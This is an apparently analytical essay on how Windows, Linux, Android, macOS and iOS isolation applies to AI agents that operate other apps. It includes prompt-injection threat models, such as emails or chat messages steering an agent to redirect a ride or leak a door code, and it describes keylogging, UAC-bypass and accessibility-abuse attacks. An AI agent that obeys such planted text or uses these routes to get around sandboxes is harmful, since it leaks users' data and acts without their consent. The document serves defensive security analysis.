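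The common weakness was that UI Access programs ran under the user's ordinary account but at High integrity. Code running inside one could take over an administrator program on the same desktop without the user seeing a prompt. Forshaw found several ways to get code into these programs. The On-Screen Keyboard, for instance, loaded a library from a location that depended on a setting the ordinary user could change. Windows also let ordinary users install signed app packages into a folder it treated as protected. Some of these methods already worked against UAC, and Microsoft had not prioritized fixing them.

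Microsoft has since moved UI Access programs to a restricted version of the hidden administrator's identity, so the ordinary user cannot access their settings. Google Project Zero expects further attacks to be harder but does not rule them out. Code that gets into any program running at High integrity can still defeat the feature.

### Agents at Medium and High

An agent that a user starts like any other program runs at Medium integrity, as do the mail program, the browser and the chat window, so UIPI doesn't block its clicks in those apps. *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (Vaughan, 2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI's Codex takes over the user's active desktop while it works. In 2002, Microsoft explained a danger by describing programs on one desktop as peers, and that description still applies to nearly every program people use daily.

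Microsoft noted in its December 2002 bulletin that nobody could carry out the timer attack over the internet, because the attacker had to log on to the machine and run a program there. An AI agent already operates other apps with the user's approval, so an attacker may need only an email to steer it.

UIPI's checks do not depend on what a program has read. Jang and colleagues describe UIPI as a relaxed form of the Biba model, a set of rules for protecting trustworthy data from corruption. The strict form forbids programs to write to more trusted places or read from less trusted ones. Windows mainly enforces the ban on writing, because administrator programs have to open ordinary files. Microsoft instead tells developers of privileged programs to check that such files are well formed, and considers everyday apps safe enough at Medium if users know where their data comes from. An agent that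 reads strangers' web pages doesn't meet that condition, and a malicious instruction in ordinary English can pass a check for well-formed input. A browser running at Low cannot send a harmful message to the mail program, but it can display a sentence that an agent at Medium reads and acts on in the mail program.

Tasks such as installing software or changing system settings often involve windows at High integrity, where a Medium-integrity agent's clicks have no effect. Microsoft's own desktop automation tool has the same limitation. For troubleshooting, Microsoft advises users to make sure UAC prompts don't appear during a run, if necessary by temporarily changing the UAC settings, which removes a protection so that the automation can run. According to Microsoft (2026), Windows sign-in dialogs have also blocked most software-generated input since January 2026, but still accept it from trusted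 assistive programs with UI Access.

A developer could get past these limits by obtaining UI Access or by running the agent as administrator, which would give everything it does an administrator's authority. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* reserves UI Access for assistive software. Some agents might qualify, since a person who cannot use a mouse could reasonably rely on one. Even then, the agent could not reach the consent prompt, because the prompt runs at System level on its own desktop.

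Windows Speech Recognition, an older assistive program, shows what could go wrong. On Windows 8.1, it ran at High integrity so that people could operate the whole computer by voice. Jang and colleagues wrote malware that ran at Medium integrity and could not click in an administrator tool directly. The malware played synthesized speech through the computer's speakers, the microphone picked it up, and Speech Recognition carried out the commands in the tool. This gave the malware an administrator's authority without its sending the tool any forbidden messages.

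An agent with UI Access would be open to the same kind of attack through the screen. The speech attack and Forshaw's bypasses all required the attacker to already have code on the machine, but a web page could be enough to mislead an agent. An attacker's program on the machine could also paint false instructions over an administrator's window, and the agent's screenshot would show them as part of that window. Developers can avoid this by keeping the agent at Medium integrity and leaving administrator steps to the user. The agent could still reach the user's mail and documents unless it ran in a separate account and session.

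## Linux: X11, Wayland and screen-reading agents

Windows compares two programs' privilege levels before it lets one click in the other's window. For decades, most Linux desktops had no such check, because their window system, X11, let programs on the same screen watch and control each other. Wayland, a newer system, removed those abilities, and the GNOME and KDE desktops stopped offering X11 sessions in 2025 and 2026. AI agents need some of the same abilities, and they can still get many of them on Wayland, sometimes without the user seeing a permission request.

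### What X11 apps can do to each other

Under X11, a program called the X server controls the screen, keyboard and mouse. Apps connect to it as clients, and it draws their windows and sends them input. X's original design treated all clients as "friends" with access to each other's data, according to the developer Egbert Eich.

Under X11, one app can read what the user types into another. On her blog The Invisible Things (2011), the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska showed how to check this with a standard diagnostic program. The command `xinput list` shows the keyboard's ID number, and `xinput test` with that number prints a code for every key pressed in any window. If the user then opens a second terminal and logs in as root, the administrator, the first terminal prints the codes for the root password. Running the two apps under different user accounts doesn't prevent this if both have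 access to the screen.

A client can also copy the whole screen and send fake input to other apps. *Wayland Compositors* (Peres, 2014) explains how fake input undermines a sandbox. Suppose an app is not allowed to open a file that its user can open. The app can fake Alt+F2, which opens a box for running commands, and type a command that reads the file. The desktop then runs the command with the user's authority. Peres calls this "confused deputy-like", and the desktop has the same role as Hardy's compiler. *Privileged File Access from Desktop Applications* (McVittie, 2019) concludes that under X11 an attacker who compromises any app has compromised every app.

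### The SECURITY extension

Since the 1990s, X11 has had a partial remedy in the SECURITY extension, which divides clients into "trusted" and "untrusted" and stops untrusted clients from interacting with trusted ones. An untrusted app therefore cannot record keystrokes meant for a trusted one. But two untrusted apps can still spy on each other, as Peter Hofmann points out in an article quoted by OSnews, so a user who distrusts both the browser and a sandboxed game cannot protect one from the other. Seaborn (2008), in *Questions about the SECURITY extension, and X security generally*, compares the extension to a multi-user operating system that allows only two users.

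Untrusted apps can use only two other X11 extensions, so they have no 3D acceleration and their keyboard layouts may break. Users cannot paste text copied in an untrusted app anywhere else. Firefox runs well under these limits, but many apps don't run at all, and hardly anyone adopted the extension that imposes the limits.

Finer rules would also have been difficult because X11 uses the same protocol for ordinary apps and for programs that manage the desktop, which need broad access to other apps' windows. Packard's *Security Ideas* proposes restricting the ordinary apps and letting the management programs work as before. An agent that operates every app would have to belong to the second group, so it would keep all the access that X11 originally allowed. Peres argues that exceptions for legitimate programs would have left X11 insecure because so many programs needed them.

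Rutkowska's Qubes operating system divides a user's apps among virtual machines and gives each one its own X server. As a result, `xinput` can record keystrokes only from apps in the same virtual machine.

### Wayland's design

In Wayland, one program, the compositor, handles both input and the screen. It receives keyboard and mouse events and decides which app gets each one. It also combines the apps' windows into the picture the user sees. Apps communicate with the compositor, and the basic protocol gives them no way to reach each other's windows.

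Peres describes three security properties for input. Confidentiality means that only the intended app receives a keystroke, integrity means that no app can forge input that seems to come from the user, and availability means that no app can capture all input and prevent the user from switching away. The basic Wayland protocol provides all three, and Peres found that X11 provided none.

Whether a window's contents were protected depended on how the app passed its image to the compositor. One older method identified each image in memory by a 32-bit number, and any program run by the same user could open an image by guessing its number. The replacement passes a file descriptor, a reference to an open file or region of memory, which a program cannot obtain by guessing. A file descriptor is nearly a capability, and it lets `cat` work with files it could not have opened itself. *The status of Wayland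 security* (Edge, 2014) reports that Mesa, the main open-source graphics library on Linux, had supported the safer method for Wayland apps since November 2013.

### What the design ruled out

A screen reader has to read what other apps display, and an on-screen keyboard has to send them input. Wayland forbids both, along with things that screenshot tools, screen sharing and screen locks need. In *Security in Wayland-based desktop environments* (2014), Dodier-Lazaro and Peres wrote that Wayland had fixed X11's problems "at the expense of usability and accessibility". Microsoft had already faced the same conflict in Windows and created the UI Access exemption.

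Peres considered two ways to grant exceptions. The compositor could give a program a fixed privilege whenever it starts, or wait for a sign that the user wants the action now, such as pressing the Print Screen key. He preferred the second because a program with a standing privilege can become a confused deputy. If a screenshot tool holds the privilege and accepts commands from other programs, any of them can use it to capture the screen. He also wanted an icon that showed which programs were using such privileges and let the user revoke them. He considered permission prompts a last resort because people approve them readily.

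He proposed a common security library for all compositors. In *Summary of the security discussions around Wayland and privileged clients*, a mailing-list thread from the same month, a developer of GNOME's compositor replied that the compositor would probably rely on whatever system ended up handling app sandboxing. Linux desktops largely took that approach, using a set of services called portals.

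### Portals, libei and the accessibility bus

A portal is a service outside an app's sandbox that asks the user for permission and then gives the app limited access to a resource. Developers designed portals for Flatpak apps, but any app can use them, as ArchWiki's *XDG Desktop Portal* explains. An agent can use one portal to see the screen and another to send input. It can also use AT-SPI, the older interface for screen readers, to read and operate apps through their accessibility trees.

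| Route | What the user sees | What the agent gets | How long it lasts | Limited to one window? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenCast portal | A dialog for choosing a monitor or window | Live video of the choice | One session, unless the user allows the app to restore it | Yes |
| RemoteDesktop portal, with or without libei | A dialog for choosing input devices and, if requested, screen content | Keyboard, pointer or touch input | One session, while the app runs, or until the user revokes it | No |
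| AT-SPI | No permission dialog | Text and controls of apps that support it, and the ability to activate the controls | While accessibility support is on | No |

With ScreenCast, the agent asks to record and the user picks what it records in a dialog. According to Stavracas Neto's *Introduce screencast session restore*, the dialog also covers whether the app may restore the session later.

Flatpak's *Remote Desktop* describes how an agent sends input through the portal. The agent creates a session, selects the kinds of device to imitate and asks the portal to start the session. After the user agrees, it can send pointer movements, clicks and keystrokes. A pointer position can refer to a place in the shared video, but the calls for typing give the agent no way to specify a window. A user might share only a mail window and allow keyboard control. The agent then sees only mail, but if the user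 clicks on a password manager while the agent is typing, the keystrokes go there.

An app's permission can outlast the task it was granted for. An app that receives lasting permission also gets a restore token, which it presents next time to avoid another dialog. Each token should work only once, but GNOME and KDE both seemed to reuse the same one, according to *Persistence in the remote desktop portal does not work across reboots*, a report in KDE's bug tracker. In March 2026, Szczygieł reported in *Remote desktop restore token is given when restore is unchecked* that KDE issued a token even when the user had cleared the box for restoring the session. KDE has fixed that bug.

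People may want agents to work unattended, which makes lasting permission attractive. Writing for Google's Chrome Remote Desktop team, Jensen (2024) said in *APIs for persistent remote access and headless/hybrid sessions* that portals suit cases where someone is at the computer to approve the session. Repeated dialogs are also a problem. In *Linux client repeatedly opens GNOME Remote Desktop permission dialogs*, a user of the remote-support program ScreenConnect complained that GNOME showed permission dialogs about eight times before the program became usable.

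libei is a library for sending emulated input to the compositor. An app that has started a RemoteDesktop session can ask for a libei connection and must then send all its input through it. Since the user has already seen the portal's dialog, libei doesn't add another, and it doesn't narrow the permission to one window either. Support varies by desktop. *Tracking issue for portal support*, a list kept by libei's developers, records finished work for GNOME but "Not planned" for wlroots, a library on which several smaller compositors are built.

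AT-SPI bypasses the compositor. Apps publish their accessibility trees, and a screen reader requests them over D-Bus, which desktop programs use to exchange messages. The screen reader can also request that an app press one of its own buttons. Sun Microsystems first implemented AT-SPI in 2001, when most Linux apps had no sandbox. Slides by Campbell (2024), a visually impaired accessibility developer, list among AT-SPI's problems that it is disconnected from the window system, assumes that apps are trustworthy and does not support sandboxing.

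Some apps don't build their accessibility trees until a screen reader seems to be running. *Inside Linux computer-use* (Bonacci, 2026) describes how Cua Driver, a program that lets agents operate Linux apps, deals with this. When it starts, it turns on the session-wide setting that a screen reader would use to show that a disabled person needs assistance. Chrome, Slack and other apps built on the Chromium browser engine then publish their trees, even if they were already open, and the agent can read them.

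### The move to Wayland in 2025 and 2026

GNOME removed its X11 session in 2025 (OMG! Ubuntu, 2025). KDE did the same in Plasma 6.8, released on October 14, 2026 (Holwerda, *KDE Plasma 6.8 released*, 2026). According to June 2026 figures in Edmundson's *EX-11*, over 95 percent of Plasma 6.6 users were already on Wayland, or about 76 percent if users of the much older Plasma 5.27 are included.

X11 apps still run on Wayland desktops through Xwayland, an X server that works inside a Wayland session, and agents can keep some of the access they had to these apps under X11. On a Wayland desktop, the standard version of Cua Driver connects to Xwayland and treats the session as X11. It can operate the apps running through Xwayland but may not see native Wayland apps. An app's protection from an agent like this therefore depends on which window system the app uses.

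Work on replacing AT-SPI has moved more slowly. Campbell's prototype, Newton, sends accessibility information through the compositor. An app can send an update to its accessibility tree with each new frame, and the compositor decides which updates reach a screen reader. In GNOME's *Update on Newton, the Wayland-native accessibility project*, Campbell explains that desktops could easily deny sandboxed apps the connection that screen readers use. Newton also has a separate tree for each window surface. That might let a user limit an agent to reading one window, although Campbell designed Newton for screen readers and does not propose such a permission.

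The Newton prototype worked with several real apps in 2024 but could not yet generate mouse clicks on Wayland. GTK's *An accessibility update* reports that developers adopted its keyboard-shortcut support for GNOME 48 in 2025, while the new protocol remained incomplete and unmerged. In March 2026, Kelloniemi was still discussing Newton's design in *Linux console hacking* with another developer, who wrote as though the work might not continue.

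GNOME's screen reader, Orca, uses special D-Bus interfaces to receive keyboard shortcuts and find the pointer. In the GNOME forum thread *My Accessibility Stack and the future on Wayland*, one contributor argued that accessibility tools need "hyper-privileged access" and proposed putting these interfaces behind a portal with a permission prompt, so that the user could control what each tool may do. The contributor added that nobody was available to do the work.

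### Reading a window and clicking a button

Suppose a user asks an agent to read an open email and then click Archive. On X11, with Cua Driver, the agent could do this as follows:

1. The driver connects to the X server and lists the open windows, including the mail window.
2. It reads the mail window's accessibility tree, which contains the message and a button named Archive. If the tree is incomplete, it can use a screenshot.
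3. It asks the mail app, through AT-SPI, to activate the button.
4. If the app doesn't support this, the driver sends a click through XTEST, an X11 extension for generating input.

The operating system doesn't ask the user to approve any of these steps. The driver could do the same in an open password manager.

On Wayland the agent needs different tools for some steps. avifenesh (2026), in *computer-use-linux*, documents a program that gives agents control of Linux desktops. On GNOME it would work roughly like this:

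1. To find the mail window, it uses an extension to GNOME Shell, the program that contains the compositor. The agent can install this extension itself, but the user has to log out and back in before it works.
2. It reads the message through AT-SPI, just as on X11. Taking a screenshot may bring up a portal dialog.
3. If the Archive button supports a "press" action, the program uses AT-SPI to activate it. The pointer does not move, and the compositor delivers no click.
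4. If the button has no such action, the program needs a real pointer event. It can request one through the RemoteDesktop portal or use `/dev/uinput`, a part of the Linux kernel that lets a program act as a virtual mouse. If neither is available, it refuses to click.

Wayland blocks the X11 methods of reading windows and sending clicks, but AT-SPI provides another way to do both. An agent can therefore finish a task on Wayland without a portal dialog if the button it needs is well labeled and it doesn't need a screenshot. It can also avoid the portal by sending input through `/dev/uinput`, if the user's account has permission to write to it.

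The program labels its actions by risk so that the agent software can ask the user before taking a consequential one. Its documentation describes these labels as "safety hints, not an authorization system", so a user who wants to approve each deletion has to rely on the agent software to ask.

A more restricted agent could use only the portals. The user would choose the mail window in a dialog and allow pointer control but not the keyboard. The agent would find the button in the video and click at its position. This would work even with apps that have poor accessibility trees, and the agent would see nothing outside the chosen window. But it would have to recognize text and buttons from pixels, while AT-SPI supplies the exact text and button names.

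### Stone's objection

In February 2012, someone asked on the Wayland developers' mailing list whether Wayland would stop the kind of attack Rutkowska had demonstrated. Stone answered that it should, but called the question "more or less irrelevant" (*Passive and active attacks via X11. Is Wayland any better?*, 2012). A hostile app in the session could repeatedly steal the clipboard's contents, or pretend to be the user's browser or terminal to collect passwords. Stone advised against giving an untrusted app any access to the desktop session.

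The objection is stronger because an ordinary Linux program can edit its user's settings files, including ones that make other programs load extra code when they start. Peres acknowledged that an attacker could use this to capture input from Wayland apps. Commenters on OSnews made the same objection in 2025, arguing that programs running under one account can already interfere with each other whatever the window system does.

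App sandboxing solves much of this problem, because a Flatpak app without access to the user's settings cannot plant code for other programs to load. If the app runs on X11, however, it can fake Alt+F2 and have the desktop run a command outside the sandbox. For this reason, Peres thought that forged input mattered little on poorly secured systems but became a problem once apps had fewer privileges than their users. The sandbox blocks attacks through files and Wayland blocks attacks through windows, so each is much less useful without the other. Neither stops an app from drawing a convincing fake password prompt.

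Programs like computer-use-linux usually run outside a sandbox with all of the user's authority, so Stone's objection applies fully to them. An agent confined by Flatpak would need a portal to see the screen or send input, and the user would at least see a request. Stone's advice is harder to follow with an agent, because it depends on deciding which programs to trust. A user may have good reason to trust the agent's developer but not the people whose emails the agent reads.

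## Android, iOS and macOS: permission to operate other apps

On Linux, agents can get around some of Wayland's limits through the interface for screen readers. Android's app sandbox has long had a similar exception, which malware has used heavily. Google now bars most AI agents in its app store from using that interface and has built a narrower one for preinstalled assistants. Apple allows any developer's agent to operate a Mac if the user grants it two broad permissions, but no outside developer's agent can operate an iPhone.

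### Android's sandbox and the accessibility service

Android runs each app under its own Linux user ID, which also owns the app's private files, so the kernel blocks other apps from opening them. Android also prevents an ordinary app from reading another app's window or tapping its buttons.

A screen reader for blind people has to read what other apps display and operate their controls. Android therefore lets an app provide an accessibility service, which the user switches on in the system settings. The service then receives the accessibility tree of whatever app is on the screen and can press buttons, enter text and swipe. It can also press Home and open a different app. A single approval covers nearly every app on the phone and lasts until the user switches the service off. The service still can't open another app's files, but it can open the app and read the same information from the screen.

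Malware developers have used all of this to make apps that read the screen, record keystrokes, press buttons and grant themselves further permissions (Paganini, 2026, *Advanced Protection Mode in Android 17 prevents apps from misusing Accessibility Services*). Some stole banking passwords. Others, such as SharkBot in 2021, filled in a transfer inside the victim's own banking app. The bank then received the request from the victim's phone and login, much as it would if an AI agent had followed a planted instruction.

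Users had to switch the service on, but an attacker could trick them into it. In 2017, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Georgia Tech published an attack called Cloak and Dagger, which combined the accessibility service with permission to draw over other apps. Apps from the Google Play store received the drawing permission automatically. In a form of clickjacking, the researchers' app covered the settings screen with a harmless-looking tutorial, leaving gaps through which the user's taps reached the real switches beneath. With both permissions, the app could record what the user typed and install a second app with every permission enabled. None of the 20 people in a study noticed the attack.

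### Restrictions on accessibility services

Google tried to restrict the interface in 2017 but retreated after developers with legitimate uses objected, according to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*. Password managers and automation tools, for instance, relied on it. Google tried again later, when Android offered other ways to build many of those features.

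Since November 2021, developers of newer apps that use the interface have had to explain why and get Google Play's approval. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* reserves the label "accessibility tool" for apps whose main purpose is to help people with disabilities. A general assistant doesn't qualify, even if some of its users have motor impairments and control it by voice. Android 13, released in 2022, made it harder to switch on accessibility services in apps installed from outside an app store. Android 14 let developers hide sensitive parts of their apps from services that are not accessibility tools.

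A Google rule that took effect on January 28, 2026 addresses AI agents more directly by prohibiting apps from using the interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". An app may still follow a fixed script that a person wrote, for example to turn on a setting whenever a certain event occurs. Accessibility tools are exempt if the autonomous feature serves their main purpose. In its preview of the rule, Google (2025) said it was needed because autonomous apps could change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

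The rule applies only to apps distributed through Google Play. Android 17 adds a technical block for people who turn on Advanced Protection Mode, an optional group of strict security settings. In this mode, only apps labeled as accessibility tools can use the interface. Developers apply that label themselves, so the block would be weak on its own, but the mode also prevents users from installing apps from unknown sources. That would make it harder for an attacker to avoid Google's review of the label.

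### Computer Control

Google's own early agent, an experimental assistant called Project Astra, used the interfaces that these rules protect. In a 2025 demonstration, it watched an Android phone through screen recording and operated it through the accessibility interface. This occupied the phone while the agent worked, and an incoming call could interrupt the task (Android Authority, *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead*, 2025). Google then built Computer Control, an Android feature for agents.

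Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a session as follows:

1. The assistant asks Android for a session and names up to six target apps, which it will operate one after another. It must hold a privileged permission, ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, which Google reserves for assistants that the phone's maker has preinstalled. Android allows one active session at a time.
2. Android shows a dialog that asks the user whether the assistant may automate those apps.
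3. If the user agrees, Android runs the target apps on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software.
4. The assistant captures a screenshot of that display, chooses an action, and sends a tap, a swipe or text to the app. It repeats this until it has finished.
5. The assistant can hand the app over to the user, for example to confirm a payment, and the user can also ask to take over.

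Android Authority found that an app can hold the privileged permission only if its digital signature matches one on a list in the operating system. A user who wants a different company's agent therefore cannot grant it this permission, as they could with the ones that apps usually request.

In Computer Control, the agent's taps and text go only to a virtual display, and its screenshots show only what is on that display. If a bank's one-time code appears on the main screen while the agent is ordering lunch, the agent doesn't see it. The user can also keep using the phone. Wayland's portals don't limit the agent in this way, and keystrokes sent through the Linux portal for remote input may land in whichever window has the focus.

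Android can stop the session from opening apps other than its targets. On desktop computers, Anthropic could not prevent a link that Claude clicked from opening Chrome, but Android's restriction would block any browser the user had not approved for the session. The restriction should also hinder action rebinding, an attack in which a malicious app changes what is on the screen between the agent's screenshot and its tap. In the early 2026 version of the code, Android kept its own permission dialogs off the virtual display, so the agent could not give a target app access to the camera. The dialog that starts a session ignored taps while another app's window covered it, which defends against attacks like Cloak and Dagger.

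Inside a target app, though, the agent has the same access as the user, including the user's login, saved addresses, past orders and stored payment card. The virtual display limits what the agent can see and touch, but it does not create a separate account. The app on that display is the copy already installed on the phone, running under the same user number, and Google states that the assistant works with the app's existing data.

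The app list also doesn't prevent one target app from influencing another. Suppose an assistant opens a session for a chat app and a ride app because the user wants to find a party's address and book a car there. A message in the chat could contain an instruction to send the car somewhere else, or to put the user's home address in a note to the driver. Both apps are on the list and approved by the user. The agent still could not open a banking app, so the attacker would gain much less than from an agent with an accessibility service.

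### Gemini's screen automation

Google's assistant Gemini uses Computer Control for screen automation, a feature still in beta in late 2026. It started in March with six ride and food apps. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google extended it to the UK, India and Japan on November 10. It is available only to adults, on some recent Pixel and Samsung phones, with a Motorola phone to follow.

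Google also restricts which apps Gemini can operate. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found the list that Google sends to Android phones, with 114 apps on the stable version of Android and 20 more on a test version. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so an imitation with the same name does not qualify. Most of the apps Google has discussed handle food, shopping or travel, but the list also includes Slack and Microsoft's Outlook and Teams, which display messages from other people. Not every listed app works yet. For example, Gemini could not yet automate Outlook directly.

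When Siddiqui asked for a dish from a nearby restaurant, Gemini opened the delivery app Zomato, found the restaurant, chose the portion size and added the dish and a free dessert to the cart. It then stopped so that Siddiqui could pay.

The permission has three settings: always allow, ask every time, and do not allow. 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* found that "ask every time" was the default in a test version. Only the Google app, which runs Gemini, could receive the permission in that version. The accompanying text warned that the app could see and interact with other apps even while they were in the background. Users also approve individual apps. *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026) reports a November test in which Singh had to accept a pop-up for each app Gemini would use. Google's help page describes a switch in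 Gemini's own settings, but Singh could not find it. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* promised switches for individual apps later in 2026.

Automation begins only when the user asks for it and ends with the task, according to Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026). While Gemini works, the user can watch its progress, stop it or take control. If the user does something else, a notification they cannot dismiss stays at the top of the screen. Google also plans to show which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. That would help a user notice if an assistant had used an app it had no reason to open, but not if a stranger's message had steered the agent inside an app the task required.

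Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* describes a firmer limit for phones that employers manage. Android prevents agents from automating apps inside a work profile, the separate area that holds an employer's apps and data. On fully managed phones, administrators can turn automation off altogether.

Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that text hidden in an app could still make Gemini place an order, change a delivery address or send a message. It advises people not to use the feature for emergencies or tasks involving sensitive information, and holds them responsible for what Gemini does, including purchases. It calls monitoring the task the most important protection, which is awkward because the feature is meant to work in the background while the user does something else.

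The safeguards also differ in who enforces them. Android controls which apps run in the session and which display the agent can see, but the pause before a payment or message depends mainly on Gemini recognizing that it has reached that step. In the developer guide, the assistant can hand over control, but Computer Control does not detect checkout pages. Google accordingly says that Gemini "may" pause for passwords and payments and "aims to" ask before sending messages, and it lists an unauthorized purchase among Gemini's possible mistakes. A planted instruction that misleads the model about what a button does could therefore also defeat the pause.

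Gemini can also work with some services through direct connections, without using the screen. Singh used these for Gmail and Google Sheets. Google warns that Gemini can share information from a chat with connected apps. These connections have their own settings, so the limits on a screen automation session don't apply to everything Gemini can reach.

### The Doubao phone

A phone maker can give an agent much broader access. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a preview phone whose built-in assistant, Doubao, could operate other apps. The assistant had INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission for sending taps and keystrokes to any app's window. Android normally reserves this permission for software signed by the phone maker, so no app from a store can obtain it.

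INJECT_EVENTS has no list of target apps, so ByteDance and the apps had to set the limits. *Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Doubao's attempts to work across apps triggered security measures in WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and that many users had their accounts restricted. ByteDance soon stopped the assistant from operating WeChat and restricted its use in financial apps. The paper attributes such conflicts partly to money, because an agent skips the advertisements that support many apps. An app that blocks an agent may therefore be protecting its business as well as its users.

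### macOS: Accessibility and Screen Recording

On a Mac, any developer can offer an agent that operates other apps. The user has to grant it permissions in the system settings, usually the two that GitHub's Copilot requires.

The macOS Accessibility permission is broader than Screen Recording. It lets a program read the text and controls in other apps' windows, press those controls, and generate clicks and keystrokes. The user cannot limit it to particular apps. Screen Recording lets a program capture the contents of other apps' windows. Without it, a screenshot shows little more than the program's own windows and the desktop background. An agent that has Accessibility but not Screen Recording can still read the text of any app that supports screen readers.

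Both permissions last until someone revokes them. Since macOS 15 (2024), the system has periodically asked users whether a program may continue to record the screen. Apple also offers a window picker, similar to the ScreenCast portal on Linux, which lets the user share one window without granting the full permission. The picker is of little use to an agent that has to switch between apps on its own.

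A third permission, Automation, is much narrower. It covers commands that one app sends directly to another, and macOS asks the user about each pair, such as whether a certain program may control Finder. But a program with the Accessibility permission can click through Finder's windows without sending it commands, so macOS never asks the user. Similarly, macOS may ask before a program opens the Documents folder, but an agent can use Finder as its deputy by having it display the folder and reading the file names from the screen.

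Permissions can also extend to programs the user did not intend to grant them to. If a user starts an agent from a terminal window, macOS generally treats the terminal as the responsible program and prompts the user to grant the terminal the permission. Commands the user later runs in that terminal can then use the same permission.

Copilot and Claude ask before they control each app, but only the agents' own software enforces those limits. macOS has already given the agents access to every app, so the approvals would offer no protection if an attacker took over the agent program. macOS protects its own permission prompts from synthetic clicks, although researchers have repeatedly found ways around this protection.

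### iOS: no general permission

iOS has no equivalent of Android's accessibility service or the Mac's Accessibility permission. Apple provides a screen reader, voice control and support for external switches, but other developers cannot build replacements that read and operate every app. A third-party agent can open another app through a link, pass it content the user chooses to share, or take part in a shortcut the user has set up. It can also receive video of the whole screen if the user starts a screen broadcast, but iOS gives it no way to tap in another app.

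A Mac may provide a way around this. Apple's iPhone Mirroring shows the user's iPhone in a window on their Mac and passes clicks in that window to the phone. An agent with permission to operate the Mac may be able to use the window like any other, without separate permission on the iPhone.

Apple's own assistant, Siri, gained much wider reach in iOS 27, released in 2026. It can search a person's emails, messages, photos and files and answer questions about what is on the screen. To act in an app, it runs actions that the developer has declared through Apple's App Intents framework. In Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a user asks Siri to send a message in a sample chat app. Siri identifies the recipient and runs the app's "send message" action without opening the app or looking for a Send button. If the developer has not declared a suitable action, Siri cannot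 tap through the app's interface instead.

Siri can nevertheless move content between apps, for example by emailing someone a reply that the user received in a chat. Because it reads strangers' messages and can also send messages, it could act as a confused deputy. The harm it can do depends on which actions the installed apps have declared and whether those actions require confirmation. Apple requires developers who let Siri send messages to provide a way to draft them too, partly so that the user can confirm a message before it is sent. According to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, written before the release, the new Siri would not be available on iPhones in the European Union at launch, or in China at all.

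### Who may hold the power

| Route | Who may hold it | Which apps it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android accessibility service | Any app the user switches on, but Google Play bars most autonomous agents | Nearly all | Until the user switches it off |
| Android Computer Control | Preinstalled assistants with an approved signature | Up to six per session | One session, though the user can approve future sessions in advance |
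| macOS Accessibility and Screen Recording | Any program the user approves | All | Until someone revokes them, with periodic questions about recording |
| Siri on iOS | Apple | Apps that have declared suitable actions | One request at a time |
| Other agents on iOS | Nobody | None | Not applicable |

On Android, the phone's built-in assistant can operate apps in ways that Google forbids to most others. On a Mac, a third-party agent can click through apps whose developers have declared no actions to Siri, so it can do things in those apps that Siri can't.

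In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to let competing assistants perform actions in Android apps in Europe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Google has until July 2027 to comply, according to Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*. Google objected that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass safeguards and endanger users.

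With more assistants, users would have to trust more developers, some of whom may be careless or dishonest. But Android could apply the same app limits, consent dialog and virtual display to rival assistants as it does to Gemini. Those controls would limit what a rival assistant could reach even if its developer had not trained it well to resist planted instructions. The pause before a payment would be harder to guarantee, because each developer would have to build it unless Google made it part of Android.

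## Isolation guarantees that an agent bypasses

App sandboxes limit what apps can do to one another, but many of those limits have little effect on an agent that has permission to operate the apps. Suppose a user keeps door codes in a notes app that has no network access, partly because an app that can't go online seems unlikely to leak them. The user asks an agent to answer some messages in a chat app, and a message from a stranger tricks the agent into doing the following:

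1. It opens the notes app and reads a door code on the screen.
2. It returns to the chat app and types the code into a reply.
3. It presses Send, and the chat app sends the reply over the internet.

The sandbox itself still works. Both apps stay confined, and the code moves between them through a program that is allowed to work in both. But the user has lost most of the benefit of six guarantees that sandboxing normally provides.

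| Guarantee | How the agent gets round it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| One app cannot read another's data | It reads what the app displays | Other apps cannot open the app's files |
| One app cannot operate another | It sends synthetic input | It can do only what the app's interface offers |
| A permission granted to one app serves only that app | It gets the app to use the permission | The app cannot use a permission it lacks |
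| Apps exchange data only through channels the system controls | It reads text in one app and types it into another | Apps cannot exchange data directly in other ways |
| An app without network access cannot send data out | It copies the data into an app that is online, or uploads a screenshot to its model | The app's own connections fail |
| Logs show which program acted | It acts through an app that is logged in as the user | The log still names the right app |

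These guarantees apply only to apps that run in a sandbox, and many newer Windows programs don't. Microsoft's *MSIX containerization overview* explains that desktop programs converted to its modern package format run at "full trust" by default, as do most programs built with its WinUI 3 toolkit. Programs running at full trust can reach most system resources directly.

### Reading and operating other apps

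Android prevents other apps from opening the notes file, but the agent doesn't need to open it. The notes app reads its own file, decrypts it if necessary and displays the text, and the agent takes a screenshot. According to *PriMobiBench* (2026), which examines privacy leaks in phone agents, these agents observe apps mainly through screenshots, which they take throughout a task. An agent looking for one note may also capture the titles of the others, or a message preview at the top of the screen.

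An agent that reads the accessibility tree may receive text that isn't visible. *Not an A11y* (2026), which examines prompt injection through Android's accessibility interface, points out that the tree can contain hidden elements as well as notifications, calendar entries and contacts. Hidden text might be private, and it might contain instructions that the user can't notice.

An agent that can use only the screen still can't copy an app's database, its encryption keys or the token that keeps the user logged in, unless the app displays them. It also has to open notes one at a time, although the app's search box makes that quicker. A desktop agent that can run commands has fewer limits, because it can often open an unsandboxed app's files directly.

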